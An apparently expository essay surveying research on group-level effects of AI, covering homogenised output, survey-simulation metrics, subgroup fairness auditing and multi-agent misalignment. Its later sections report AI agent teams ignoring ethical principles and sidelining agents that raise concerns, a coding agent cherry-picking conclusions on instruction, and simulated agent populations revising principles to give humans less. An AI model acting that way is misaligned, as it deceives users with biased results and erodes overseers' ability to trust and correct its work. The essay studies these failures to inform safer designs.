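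Originality came with modestly lower technical quality, as scored by a language model. But the camera pitches were still more diverse when Jo and Raghavan compared only texts with the same quality score, so worse writing does not fully explain the gain in diversity.

Competition may have contributed to the effect, because participants competed for a limited number of originality bonuses, while everyone could earn the quality bonus. Jo and Raghavan eventually paid everyone the same fixed bonus, so they never had to score originality to determine payments. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to the promise of an originality bonus, but not whether a working score would resist manipulation.

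Even so, the trials show that a reward paid to an individual can include a term measured on the group. One version would be

reward = quality − λ × average similarity to everyone else's text,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a magazine's writers can submit an AI draft with a quality of 8 or their own text with a quality of 7. All the AI drafts are alike, and every other text is unique. The editor values an issue at its average quality minus twice the share of pairs that are alike.

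If the magazine pays for quality alone, everyone submits an AI draft. Each text improves from 7 to 8, but the issue as a whole falls from 7 to 8 − 2 = 6. This is a reversal by interaction, because the harm from each AI draft depends on how many other AI drafts there are.

With λ at 2, an AI draft scores 8 − 2g when a share g of the other writers submit one. Writers will switch to AI drafts until that score falls to 7, which happens when half of them have switched. The issue is then worth 7.5 − 2 × ¼ = 7, no better than if nobody had used AI. The penalty is too small because each new AI draft also makes the existing ones less distinctive, and its own score doesn't reflect that. Doubling λ to 4 accounts for the loss of distinctiveness in both drafts of each similar pair. Only a quarter of the writers then use AI drafts, and the issue is worth 7.125, the highest value possible in this example.

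Developers could add a similar term when training a model, by generating many responses to one prompt and giving less reward to those that resemble the rest. They would need to keep the quality term, because otherwise the model could earn reward for gibberish that differs from the other responses. They would also have to choose the comparison group, because a story that is unusual in a class of fifty can be common among a million users' stories.

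### Coding agents that analyse the same data

Data analysis can also produce varied results, although people might expect less variety from it than from stories and sales pitches. An earlier study gave 73 teams of social scientists the same data on whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the same task to two AI agents that write and run their own code, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent did it 20 times from scratch, and the researchers compared the results with those of 20 of the human teams.

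The agents used a range of methods. Claude Code ran an average of 53 statistical models per attempt, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for the human teams. Because many models can still be similar, Alizadeh and colleagues also described each model by 174 yes-or-no choices, such as which countries to include. For each pair of models, they divided the number of choices both made by the number at least one made. The median similarity was about 0.45 for pairs from the human teams and for pairs from Claude Code, but 0.70 for pairs from Codex. On this measure, Claude Code was about as varied as the humans and Codex was clearly less varied, although the paper describes Codex as matching human diversity.

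Both agents also varied less than the human teams in whether they included Eastern European countries, a choice that had mattered a great deal among those teams. A quarter of the teams included these countries, compared with 10% of Claude Code's attempts and 5% of Codex's. Counting the number of models alone would not reveal this difference.

The estimates were broadly similar to the human ones, but the prompt could easily change Claude Code's conclusions. When the researchers told it to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, the number of attempts in which it concluded that the hypothesis was supported rose from 2 of 20 to 18 of 20, though its estimates hardly changed. Codex's count rose only from 3 to 5. Anyone who treated Claude Code's 20 conclusions as independent opinions would have mistaken the effect of a single sentence in the prompt for near-unanimous agreement.

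The study covered only one research question, and its agents worked alone instead of assisting people, so it doesn't show what happens when thousands of scientists use the same assistant. But it is evidence against the idea that AI always narrows a group's methods. Whether it does seems to depend on the system and on which choices one examines.

### When uniformity is a loss

Some uniformity is harmless or useful. If a thousand people ask how to convert miles to kilometres, they should all get the same answer. Hao and colleagues point out that overlapping research can help scientists check one another's results and turn discoveries into reliable solutions.

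Variety matters more when a group needs only one of its members to succeed. Suppose 20 engineers each propose a cause for a fault. Working alone, they come up with eight distinct ideas, each with an independent 10% chance of being right. With an AI assistant, they come up with only two, each with an independent 20% chance. Every engineer is twice as likely to be right, but the chance that at least one idea is right falls from 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, to 1 − 0.8², or 36%. The two ideas would each need about a 34% chance of being right to match the original 57%. If the 20 engineers were instead repairing 20 unrelated machines, only their individual chances would matter, and the assistant would clearly help.

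The people who gain from AI assistance are often not the ones who bear the loss. An engineer who copies a good suggestion saves time, but the company has fewer leads to follow. A scientist who moves to a data-rich topic may earn more citations, while patients with a poorly documented disease could wait longer for research on it. There may also be fewer places for newcomers. Hao and colleagues found that teams using AI had an average of 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 on other teams, though computational projects may need fewer people anyway.

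Ratings of single responses cannot detect this loss of variety. Twenty copies of a story that scores 8 have the same average as twenty different stories that each score 8. More raters or finer scores would not help, because variety depends on how the stories compare with each other. Reward models have the same limitation. A rater who has read a hundred stories about a narrator waking up may mark down the next one, but that score then depends on the other stories too.

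Developers can get the missing information by comparing the responses different users receive to similar requests. They should also compare what users finally write or decide, because participants in Jo and Raghavan's trials removed much of the similarity among the chatbot's responses before submitting their work.

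## Test scores that change with the grouping

The variety of a group's answers also matters when a language model stands in for the group. Surveys are slow and expensive, so some researchers describe a person to a model, ask how that person would answer, and use the replies in place of real ones. They can judge the simulation by how well it predicts each person's answer, or only by how well it matches the share of people giving each answer. A change that improves one can worsen the other.

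### Matching people and matching the population

Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, tested GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 340 people who had answered a 2022 survey of Americans. The models used each person's sex, age, education, income, religion and party to predict whether the person thought vaccines were safe and how much confidence they had in the federal government's oversight of Covid-19 vaccine safety. Six prompts put the person's party first, last or in the middle, and presented the profile either as casual sentences or as a formal survey record.

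They measured agreement with individuals by weighted kappa,

κ = 1 − MSE/D, where D = Var(Y) + Var(P) + (Ȳ − P̄)².

Y stands for the real answers, P for the predictions, and MSE for the average squared difference between them. D is the average squared difference we would expect if the predictions kept their average and spread but had no relation to the answers. Perfect predictions give a κ of 1, and unrelated ones give 0.

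The population-level measure was the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of steps along the scale that people would have to move to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. A distance of 0.1 is equivalent to moving 10 people in 100 by one category. The distance doesn't depend on who gave which answer, so a model could score a perfect zero while being wrong about everyone.

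On confidence in federal oversight, the formal prompts raised Claude's κ by 0.046 on average but increased its distance from the real distribution by 0.036, which is equivalent to moving about 12 of the 340 people by one category. The same prompts brought the other two models closer to the real distribution.

κ rose even though Claude's mean squared error also rose, by 0.017. The gain came from D, which grew because the spread and average of the predictions changed. An invented example with ten people shows how this can happen.

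| | A great deal (1) | Only some (2) | Hardly any (3) | MSE | κ | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 4 | 4 | 2 | – | – | – |
| Predictions, first prompt | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Predictions, second prompt | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.7 |

With the second prompt, the model predicts "only some" for all four people who said "a great deal" and for one who said "only some", and "hardly any" for the other five. It is too pessimistic about most of them, but it puts them in roughly the right order. D rises from 0.6 to 1.3, so κ improves even though the errors are larger. A health agency that wants to telephone the least confident people would prefer the second set of predictions, while one estimating how many people lack confidence would do better with the first.

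So the conflict in Claude's results is partly between two ways of scoring individuals. By squared error, the formal prompts made Claude worse at both levels. The levels conflicted more genuinely when party came last in the profile, where the formal prompt reduced Claude's average absolute error by 0.044 but increased the distance by 0.038. Neither change quite remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

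A follow-up experiment tested the formal prompt's layout and wording separately. For Claude on this question, listing the profile as labelled fields reduced the distance by 0.090, while the formal wording increased it by 0.137. A researcher could keep the list and drop the formal wording, although the right choice may differ for another model or question. It may also be better not to use a language model, because with the basic prompt, language models had a lower κ than an ordinary statistical model using the same six facts in four of the six combinations of language model and question.

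Averages over all 340 people also hid large differences between groups. On a five-point scale for vaccine safety, Claude's predictions were off by an average of 0.60 points for Democrats and 1.62 for Republicans.

### Fairness training and ambiguous questions

Pooling different kinds of question can hide a loss in the same way. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* found losses in ambiguous contexts that the pooled results hid. The researchers trained each of three small open models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) to prefer the correct answers to 3,847 questions about gender from BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark of social bias. They then tested the models on other gender questions and on attributes the training had not targeted, such as age, religion and disability.

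Half of BBQ's questions leave out the information needed to answer them. In one, two parents are choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the model has to say who is a good teacher. The correct choice is "not answerable". Another version adds that the man has more experience and the woman has many bad reviews, so the correct answer is the man.

Pooled accuracy rose for every attribute in all three models. For physical appearance, the changes in percentage points were as follows.

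| | All questions | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +6.5 | −11.0 | +25.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +3.0 | −14.3 | +20.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.2 | −2.4 | +8.8 |

Llama's accuracy on ambiguous questions about appearance fell from 57.6% to 43.3%, but its accuracy on clear questions rose by more. BBQ has equal numbers of each, so the pooled score rose. It would have fallen if more than about 59% of the questions had been ambiguous. Someone who wants to use the model to screen job applications, where the facts are often incomplete, should give ambiguous questions more weight than they get in BBQ.

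The other losses were less consistent. Llama's accuracy on ambiguous questions fell from 73.4% to 67.8% for sexual orientation and from 50.8% to 46.8% for disability. Neither of the other models had a significant loss on these attributes, and both improved on disability.

One possible explanation is that training made the models more likely to name a person, which raises accuracy when the facts support an answer and lowers it when they don't. But the study measured only accuracy, and a model that picks between two people at random will lose accuracy on ambiguous questions without favouring either group. The losses show that the models became less cautious on questions about appearance, but not that their wrong answers followed stereotypes more often.

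### Fair by race and fair by sex

An evaluator can also check every group on a list and still miss unfairness to people who belong to two of them. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. In a less extreme version, a bank uses a classifier to decide on 400 loan applications.

| | Men | Women | Both |
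|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants approved | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| White applicants approved | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| All approved | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

The approval rate is 50% for each race and each sex, but 20% for Black women and white men. Merging these subgroups averages out the differences between them, as with the city whose quarters could be combined into halves in two ways. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering and point out that it can happen without intent to deceive.

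To fix this, they require fairness across a large family of subgroups. For each subgroup, they multiply α, its share of the population, by β, the gap between its rate and the overall rate. The classifier passes if no subgroup's αβ exceeds a chosen limit. For Black women in the example, αβ is 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075.

Multiplying by the group's size makes the measure more stable, because rates in small groups are unreliable. But it also does little to protect small groups. With a limit of 0.01, a bank that approves half of all applicants could refuse everyone in a group that makes up 2% of applicants.

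Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 full combinations, and 40 produce more than a trillion, so an auditor cannot always check every subgroup one by one. Kearns and colleagues showed that auditing the subgroups is equivalent to a familiar machine learning problem, predicting the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes alone.

Someone who guesses the bank's decisions from an applicant's race alone, or sex alone, will be right half the time. If they instead guess refusal for Black women and approval for everyone else, they will be right for 80 Black women, 80 Black men, 20 white men and 80 white women, or 65% of applicants. In general, when half of all applicants get loans, guessing one outcome for a subgroup and the opposite for everyone else can be right with probability ½ + 2αβ. The subgroup with the largest αβ therefore gives the best guesses.

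Agnostic learning is the problem of finding the best rule in a family, even if none fits perfectly. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no efficient method can always solve it, even for simple families such as combinations of yes-or-no attributes. But ordinary learning methods often work well on real data, and an auditor can use them to look for unfair treatment. The auditor can directly check any badly treated subgroup they find, but they may find none even when one exists.

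Kearns and colleagues also turned the audit into a training method. In each round, an auditor looks for the subgroup with the largest violation, and a learner adjusts the classifier to reduce its errors and the violations found so far. They tested this on data from 1,994 US communities, predicting which ones had high rates of violent crime. They measured unfairness by comparing false positive rates, meaning how often the classifier labelled low-crime communities as high-crime.

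*An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018) reported that the method cut the largest αβ on these data from 0.026 to below 0.005, while the error rate rose from 12% to 16%. For a subgroup containing a tenth of the population, this would mean reducing a gap of 26 percentage points to less than 5. These results are for the training data, so performance on new communities could be worse. The subgroups were sets of communities with particular racial mixes, and equal error rates across communities do not guarantee equal treatment of the people living in them.

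The follow-up tested whether fairness on each attribute separately would be enough in practice. On three of four datasets, equalising error rates by single attributes left considerably more subgroup unfairness than the new, more demanding method did. On the fourth, a set of law school records, it made the subgroups nearly as fair as the new method did.

*Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) gives an efficient method for a variant of the auditing problem and proves that the method cannot extend far to richer families of subgroups. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a related requirement, multicalibration, independently of Kearns and colleagues and at about the same time. Calibration means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and multicalibration requires this within every group in a large collection.

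*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta uses a multicalibration method in hundreds of production models without having to list the protected groups. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies multicalibration to predictions of how reliable language models are and studies how adding groups affects the overall error.

### Differences that appear by chance

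An auditor who compares enough groups will find a difference even if the system treats everyone alike. Kearns and colleagues give the extreme case of a group defined as the people a classifier got wrong. Any imperfect classifier is wrong about everyone in that group, so the auditor has to define the groups without looking at the errors.

Tests can produce false alarms even when the groups are sensible. A test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of showing a difference when there is none. If there are no real differences, 20 independent tests have a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of producing at least one false alarm. With 738 such tests, an auditor should expect about 37 false alarms.

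The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* reports no such correction. It compared nine untargeted attributes in three models on ambiguous questions, so the corrected threshold for these 27 tests would be 0.05/27, or about 0.0019. The losses for physical appearance meet this threshold in all three models (p < 0.001), but Llama's losses for sexual orientation (p = 0.003) and disability (p = 0.011) do not.

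The results for Qwen need more caution because the same table gives a p-value of 1.611, and no probability can exceed 1. The losses for physical appearance in Mistral and Llama are large and convincing. The evidence on sexual orientation and disability is weak enough that someone should repeat the test before relying on it.

Bonferroni's correction can also hide real differences, especially in small groups. Many researchers instead control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported differences that are false alarms. When Huang and Lee compared prompts, 10 of 24 changes in κ looked significant before correction. Seven remained significant after they controlled the false discovery rate, and five after they used Bonferroni's method. Claude's worse match to the population, averaged over the positions of party, remained significant after they controlled the false discovery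 rate.

The right choice depends on which mistake would do more harm. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) examined COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Using records on 6,781 people, they tested 58 subgroups defined by race, sex and age, looking for false positive rates more than five percentage points above the average. They allowed up to 10% of the flagged groups, on average, to be false alarms, because a false alarm mainly leads to further investigation.

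A test that finds no significant difference is not enough to declare a group safe, because it may have had too little data. Cherian and Candès therefore also developed limits on how badly a system could be treating each group, and these limits hold for all the groups at once. If a group's limit is unacceptably high, the auditor cannot certify that the system treats that group fairly.

Correction does not help if the test measures the wrong thing. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) studied how language models rate invented people in India on traits such as anxiety and depression. Many audits flag a combination of identities if its ratings lie further from a reference, such as the population average, than those of either identity alone. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. These audits would flag Muslim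 women, whose ratings lie √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the reference, even though the combination adds nothing to the two separate effects.

Rahul and colleagues tested this by building 150 datasets in which the separate effects were real but the combinations had no effect of their own. With a standard significance test, the common rule wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 out of 738 combinations. Their own method, which compares each combination with the sum of the separate effects and corrects for the number of tests, wrongly flagged an average of 0.09. Rounding the ratings to whole numbers, as in a real questionnaire, made their method less reliable, with at least one false alarm in 20% of datasets.

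In the real answers of 13 open models, the new method flagged 3.0% of combinations on average, compared with 7.1% for the common rule. People in the other combinations may still face unfairness, because two separate disadvantages leave a person worse off than one. An audit like that of Kearns and colleagues would count the total disadvantage. The new method helps show whether correcting each bias separately would be enough.

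### Small groups and advance choices

Dividing people more finely also leaves less data on each group. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) evaluated predictions of patients' deaths across 30 combinations of ethnicity, sex and insurance. The groups ranged from 9 to 817 patients, and half had five deaths or fewer. The model correctly predicted between 33% and 100% of deaths, depending on the group.

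Much of that range could be noise. Suppose a model correctly predicts 80% of deaths in every group. In a group with five deaths, it has a 33% chance of predicting all five and a 26% chance of predicting three or fewer. Its predictions would therefore look perfect for some groups and very poor for others, even though it is equally accurate for all of them. The researchers focused their main comparison on groups with at least 100 patients and at least five deaths, which removes the least reliable figures but still leaves some groups with very few deaths.

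The most direct protection against chance findings is to choose the groups, the measure and the minimum group size before looking at the results. *meval* (2025), which describes a software toolbox for this kind of analysis, warns that picking groups to test after seeing their scores amounts to inventing a hypothesis to fit the data. It adds that comparing every subgroup with every other requires so many tests that correcting for them may hide substantial differences. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reduces the number of tests by comparing each subgroup only with everyone outside it.

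A fixed list can miss a group that nobody thought of, as in the loan example. *SubROC* (2025) offers a way to find such groups by dividing the data into two parts, searching one for subgroups with unusual results, and testing those subgroups on the other. The auditor then has to correct only for the groups that reach the second stage. However, each part contains fewer people, which makes small groups even harder to assess.

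Huang and Lee ran a similar check on their prompts. They had chosen their main comparisons after looking at the results, which makes those comparisons less convincing. But before trying two new versions of the formal prompt, they wrote down what would count as the same overall pattern, and both versions met that standard. Claude's match to the population on confidence in federal oversight got worse with these versions too. Because the check used the same 340 people, it shows that the result does not depend on one wording, but not that it would hold for other people.

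Evaluators of language models can often create more data where they need it. Rahul and colleagues had too few invented people to test many combinations of caste and social class, so they wrote matched versions of the same person, changing only those two labels. They found an effect of the combination in 12 of 13 open models. A hospital can't create more patients with a rare combination of characteristics, so it may have to pool several years of records or work with other hospitals before it can tell whether a model works well for those patients.

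## Agents that behave well alone and badly together

Developers call a model aligned if it behaves as its makers or users intend. Safety tests usually examine one copy of a model at a time, but companies now run many copies together as agents that message one another, divide up work and act on the results. Several recent studies have found groups of agents acting in ways that the same agents would not alone. These are reversals by interaction, because what each agent does depends on the others.

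### Fifty agents and two opinions

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 50 agents that all ran on the same language model. Each agent supported one of two opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". At each step, the researchers picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the other 49 agents' opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, so they didn't know which opinion they had supported before.

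The study covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. In almost every case, two numbers were enough to describe how an agent responded. Let m be the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 when everyone supports B to 1 when everyone supports A. The probability that an agent picks A is then

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

This is an S-shaped curve like the one in a reward model. β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures the agent's own leaning and is positive if the agent favours A. Physicists use the same equation in the Curie-Weiss model of a magnet, where each atom tends to point the same way as the rest while an outside field pulls them all in one direction. Just as a magnet can stay magnetised against a weak field, a group of agents can keep an opinion that its members individually lean against.

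Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1, so that an agent facing an evenly split group picks A about 60% of the time.

| Agents supporting A | Chance that the next agent picks A | Support for A |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | Stable |
| 10% | 6% | Falls |
| 30% | 23% | Falls |
| 40% | 40% | Tipping point |
| 50% | 60% | Rises |
| 70% | 88% | Rises |
| 99% | 99% | Stable |

A group that starts with more than about 40% support for A will probably end up almost unanimous for A. If it starts with less, it will probably end up with 97% supporting B, even though every agent leans towards A. The group could eventually switch to A by chance, but that might take a very long time, so physicists call the B majority metastable.

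In general, a group settles where m = tanh[β(m + h)]. It can get stuck on the disfavoured side only if β is greater than 1 and the leaning is weak enough:

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) arctanh √(1 − 1/β).

When β is 2, the limit is about 0.27, at which agents pick A 74% of the time in an evenly split group. When β is 3, even agents that pick A 93% of the time in such a group can get stuck supporting B.

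Google's Gemma 3 27B did this on the choice between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly split always moved to self-identification. When 70% of the agents started on biological sex classification, some groups settled on each option, and when 90% did, nearly all groups stayed with it. On energy, however, Gemma groups returned to renewables from every starting point. Groups running the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B never got stuck on the gender question, and *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) also found that this model hardly conforms.

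According to the formula, Gemma groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT. De Marzo and colleagues checked the formula on 20 pairs per model, starting each group with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side. The formula correctly separated the pairs where groups stayed on that side from the pairs where they recovered.

A group goes wrong only if something first puts it on the wrong side of its tipping point, so these percentages do not mean that most groups will go wrong in practice. The researchers pushed groups across with stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion. On the gender question, 35 of them moved a Gemma group of 50 to the disfavoured side, and the group stayed there after they left. On the energy question, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. In the example above, the study's equations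 imply that about 15 stubborn supporters of B would tip a group of 50 away from A. Removing them would not bring the group back, but adding about six stubborn supporters of A would.

In this minimal set-up, agents saw labels instead of arguments, and models that can reason before answering had reasoning switched off or set to a minimum. Rewording the instructions also moved some opinion pairs in or out of the range where groups get stuck. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that models conformed readily to answers close to their own but hardly at all to distant ones, so a real discussion might be harder to tip. Better models may not solve the problem. De Marzo and colleagues found that the larger model in a family usually followed the majority more strongly, although the difference was pronounced in only one of three families.

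### How the outcome depends on group size

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that had to settle on a shared word. In each encounter, two randomly chosen agents each said one of two words. Both gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered its last five encounters but was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

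An agent with this much memory can be in 1,365 different states. The researchers measured how likely a model was to say each word in every state, then ran the simulations from those probabilities instead of querying the model each time. They tested four models on eleven pairs of words, running 1,000 simulations with groups of 24 agents for each combination of model and word pair.

The words that groups settled on departed in three ways from agents' initial leanings, meaning the words they tended to say before they had interacted with other agents. All three patterns appeared with both Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o. With "American" and "Mexican", groups amplified an existing leaning towards "Mexican". With "White" and "African", agents had no initial leaning, but groups tended to settle on "African". With "straight" and "gay", agents initially favoured "straight", but groups usually settled on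 "gay".

A simple invented rule shows how the third outcome can happen. Suppose an agent with no memory says A 60% of the time. After a mismatch, the agent that said A switches to B and the other stays with B. Two such agents settle on A only if both say it in the first round, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. The other 64% of the time they settle on B. In a large group where everyone meets a new partner each round, the share saying A falls from 60% to 36%, then 13%, then 2%, so the group almost always settles on B.

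Larger groups in the study were also more predictable. For GPT-4o, the chance of settling on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100% as the group grew. Llama's switch from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more, so a developer who tested five agents would have missed it. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A few lucky early matches can decide the result in a small group, but in a large group the luck averages out and the result depends on how agents respond to matches and mismatches. However, for two of the word pairs, large Llama groups often failed to settle on either word.

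In the conformity study, an agent's leaning h tended to shrink as the list of peers grew from 20 to 500, while β held steady or rose. An agent's "own" opinion therefore depended partly on how many peers it saw, and larger groups were probably at least as easy to trap.

### Teams with a task

Interaction can also help. *Collective Emergent Alignment* (2026) found that agents generally reasoned better after exchanging information than after putting comparable effort into revising their own answers. Das and Roy (2026), in *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?*, examined when groups improve. Their agents first answered questions alone, then discussed them in groups where some agents had more influence than others. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the start to the end of the discussion.

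| | School mathematics | Broad knowledge | Hard science | Simulated household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied agents, no planned hierarchy | +0.5 | +2.0 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| Most influence for the most competent | +3.5 | +5.0 | +0.1 | +3.9 |
| Influence unrelated to competence | −1.1 | −1.9 | +0.3 | −0.8 |
| Most influence for the least competent | −2.8 | −5.4 | −0.8 | −1.8 |

Variety alone helped only a little. Agents generally accepted strong, correct evidence from anyone, but were more likely to accept weak or wrong evidence if it came from a high-status agent. Disagreement shrank whether the groups were getting better or worse, so agreement was not a sign that the agents were right.

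*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the behavior of single agents and teams running on the same model across 12 tasks. In ten of them, the agents wrote business proposals for situations in which US federal agencies had taken action against real companies. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals were better for business but scored 0.48 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, for following the principles in Claude's published constitution. Single agents refused more often, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap. In the teams, agents with narrow jobs such as web searches tended to ignore ethics. Agents that raised concerns got no reply, and the others then stopped emailing them.

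With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap shrank to 0.05 on the proposals but did not shrink on a news recommendation task. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini showed little or no gap, but GPT-4.1 also scored poorly when it worked alone.

The improvement did not continue steadily in later models. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because treating only the 27 sepsis patients needed to reach 95% would bring the average to $1,445. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by a manager and eight coders than for programs built by one agent. The gap was about 35 points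 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. On another task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested, so neither a model's general ability nor its result on one task reliably predicts how its teams will behave.

Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a crowd to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to check the whole program for harm, and more likely to ignore or explain away the harm they found. Ordinary peer review did not reliably help, but the gap between teams and single agents closed when the manager wrote a shared safety document and made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program. The model had not changed, so the original division of work was a large part of the problem.

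### Populations that change their members

All these agents keep the same underlying model throughout. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) uses game theory to study what happens when agents can also be replaced or rewritten. The agents grow hops or barley, trade to make beer, and split the beer between giving it to humans and expanding their own farms. Farms that keep more beer gain more new farms, which inherit their written principles, so generosity to humans is a handicap. But agents can see one another's principles and refuse to trade.

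Farms that share with humans and trade with anyone lose out to selfish farms. Refusing to trade with selfish partners doesn't permanently solve this, because farms can stop enforcing the rule without penalty, and once enough have stopped, selfish farms can move in. A second rule that punishes farms for not enforcing the first has the same problem, because farms can stop enforcing the second rule without penalty too. Chassang proves that every finite series of such rules has this weakness. A stricter norm does resist a small number of newcomers. Under it, farms refuse to trade with anyone who stops following any part of the norm, including this requirement to refuse trade.

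But a population of norm followers does not resist a steady supply of selfish farms. If norm followers give away half their beer, selfish farms outgrow them once more than a third of the population is selfish. This is another tipping point, and it is easier to cross in the selfish direction. When farms change principles very rarely, everyone in a population of 11 farms would follow the norm only about 0.1% of the time, and in larger populations even less often.

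Chassang's main constructive proposition is that agents do better if they share with humans and enforce only while they hold a large enough majority. Under certain conditions, and if changes of principle are very rare, such a population spends at least half its time with everyone following this rule and sharing with humans. However, when these agents are in a minority, they give humans nothing.

Chassang also ran simulations in which a language model made the decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds and revised their principles after each round. Every farm began with the principle of giving humans about half the beer.

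| Starting principles | Share of beer given to humans | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|
| Share, trade with anyone | 14% | 99% |
| Refuse partners who don't share | 22% | 92% |
| Strict norm | 27% | 76% |
| Flexible version of the norm | 33% | 77% |

The flexible version did best, although it required farms to keep sharing 30% with uncommitted partners instead of stopping altogether. The strict norm blocked so many trades that humans received hardly more beer than under the simpler rule. The share fell over time in every version, and averaged about 6% in the last 20 rounds for the first three. The simulation is a harsh test because principles changed far more often than the theory assumes. It also assumes that agents can read one another's true principles, which may not be possible with real systems.

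An agent could behave exactly as its principles require while competition and careless revision replace those principles, which is a different danger from peer pressure. A developer who tested every agent at the start would find nothing wrong, but could detect the change by testing them again later.

### Whether alignment composes

Shen and colleagues conclude that alignment does not compose by default, so a group of aligned agents is not itself aligned unless someone organises it to preserve the rules they share. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, makes the stronger claim that alignment does not compose. Großmann argues that if developers rely on a single-agent test to justify releasing a model, the result has to hold when that model interacts with other aligned models. If they need a separate test for groups, the original guarantee has not carried over.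 The same difficulty arises again when groups of agents interact with people and institutions.

Großmann also raises the main reservation about the evidence, which is that the studies define alignment differently and none establishes that its agents were fully aligned before they interacted. De Marzo and colleagues count an agent as aligned if it follows its default opinion, whereas Shen and colleagues judge agents against a developer's written principles. Flint and colleagues count a departure from agents' first choice of word as misalignment. *Collective Emergent Alignment* uses "alignment" to mean reasoning that agrees with a reference solution, which has little to do with ethics.

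The definition matters a great deal in the conformity study, whose opinion pairs include coffee and tea. A group that leans towards tea but gets stuck on coffee counts as misaligned. If a model leaned towards a harmful opinion, a group that moved away from it would also count as misaligned. The mathematics would still be correct, even though the change would be an improvement.

The evidence suggests that a model can pass the usual tests alone and still behave worse in a group, but it does not show that perfectly aligned agents form a misaligned group. Developers also cannot assume that adding well-behaved agents will help. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) reports 1,584 group simulations in which raising the share of agents with alignment instructions reduced harmful group behaviour in English but increased it in Japanese. Harmful behaviour fell in half of the 16 languages tested and rose in the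 other half.

Part of the failure comes from testing individual agents incompletely. De Marzo and colleagues and Flint and colleagues could predict what groups would do from the responses of a single model. The single model already tended to follow a wrong majority, or to give way after a mismatch, but a test that only records an agent's first choice doesn't reveal this. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) includes a fuller test, in which a model answers a question after seeing seven peers give the same wrong answer. Training agents to ignore their peers would be too crude a response, however, because the gains Das and Roy found depended on agents listening to those who knew more.

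Even a complete test of an individual agent may not show what a group of them will do. In the example with β at 2, identical agents can end up almost unanimous for A or for B. Their response curve shows that both outcomes are possible, but which one occurs depends on where the group started and who has influenced it since. A group can also fail when no agent is at fault. Suppose two agents each control one ambulance and can't communicate. Two accidents happen, and each agent sends its ambulance to the nearer one, which is the same for both. Either choice would be right if the agent were alone, but together they leave the other accident unattended. The remedy is a shared dispatcher or a radio.

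### What a test of a population would measure

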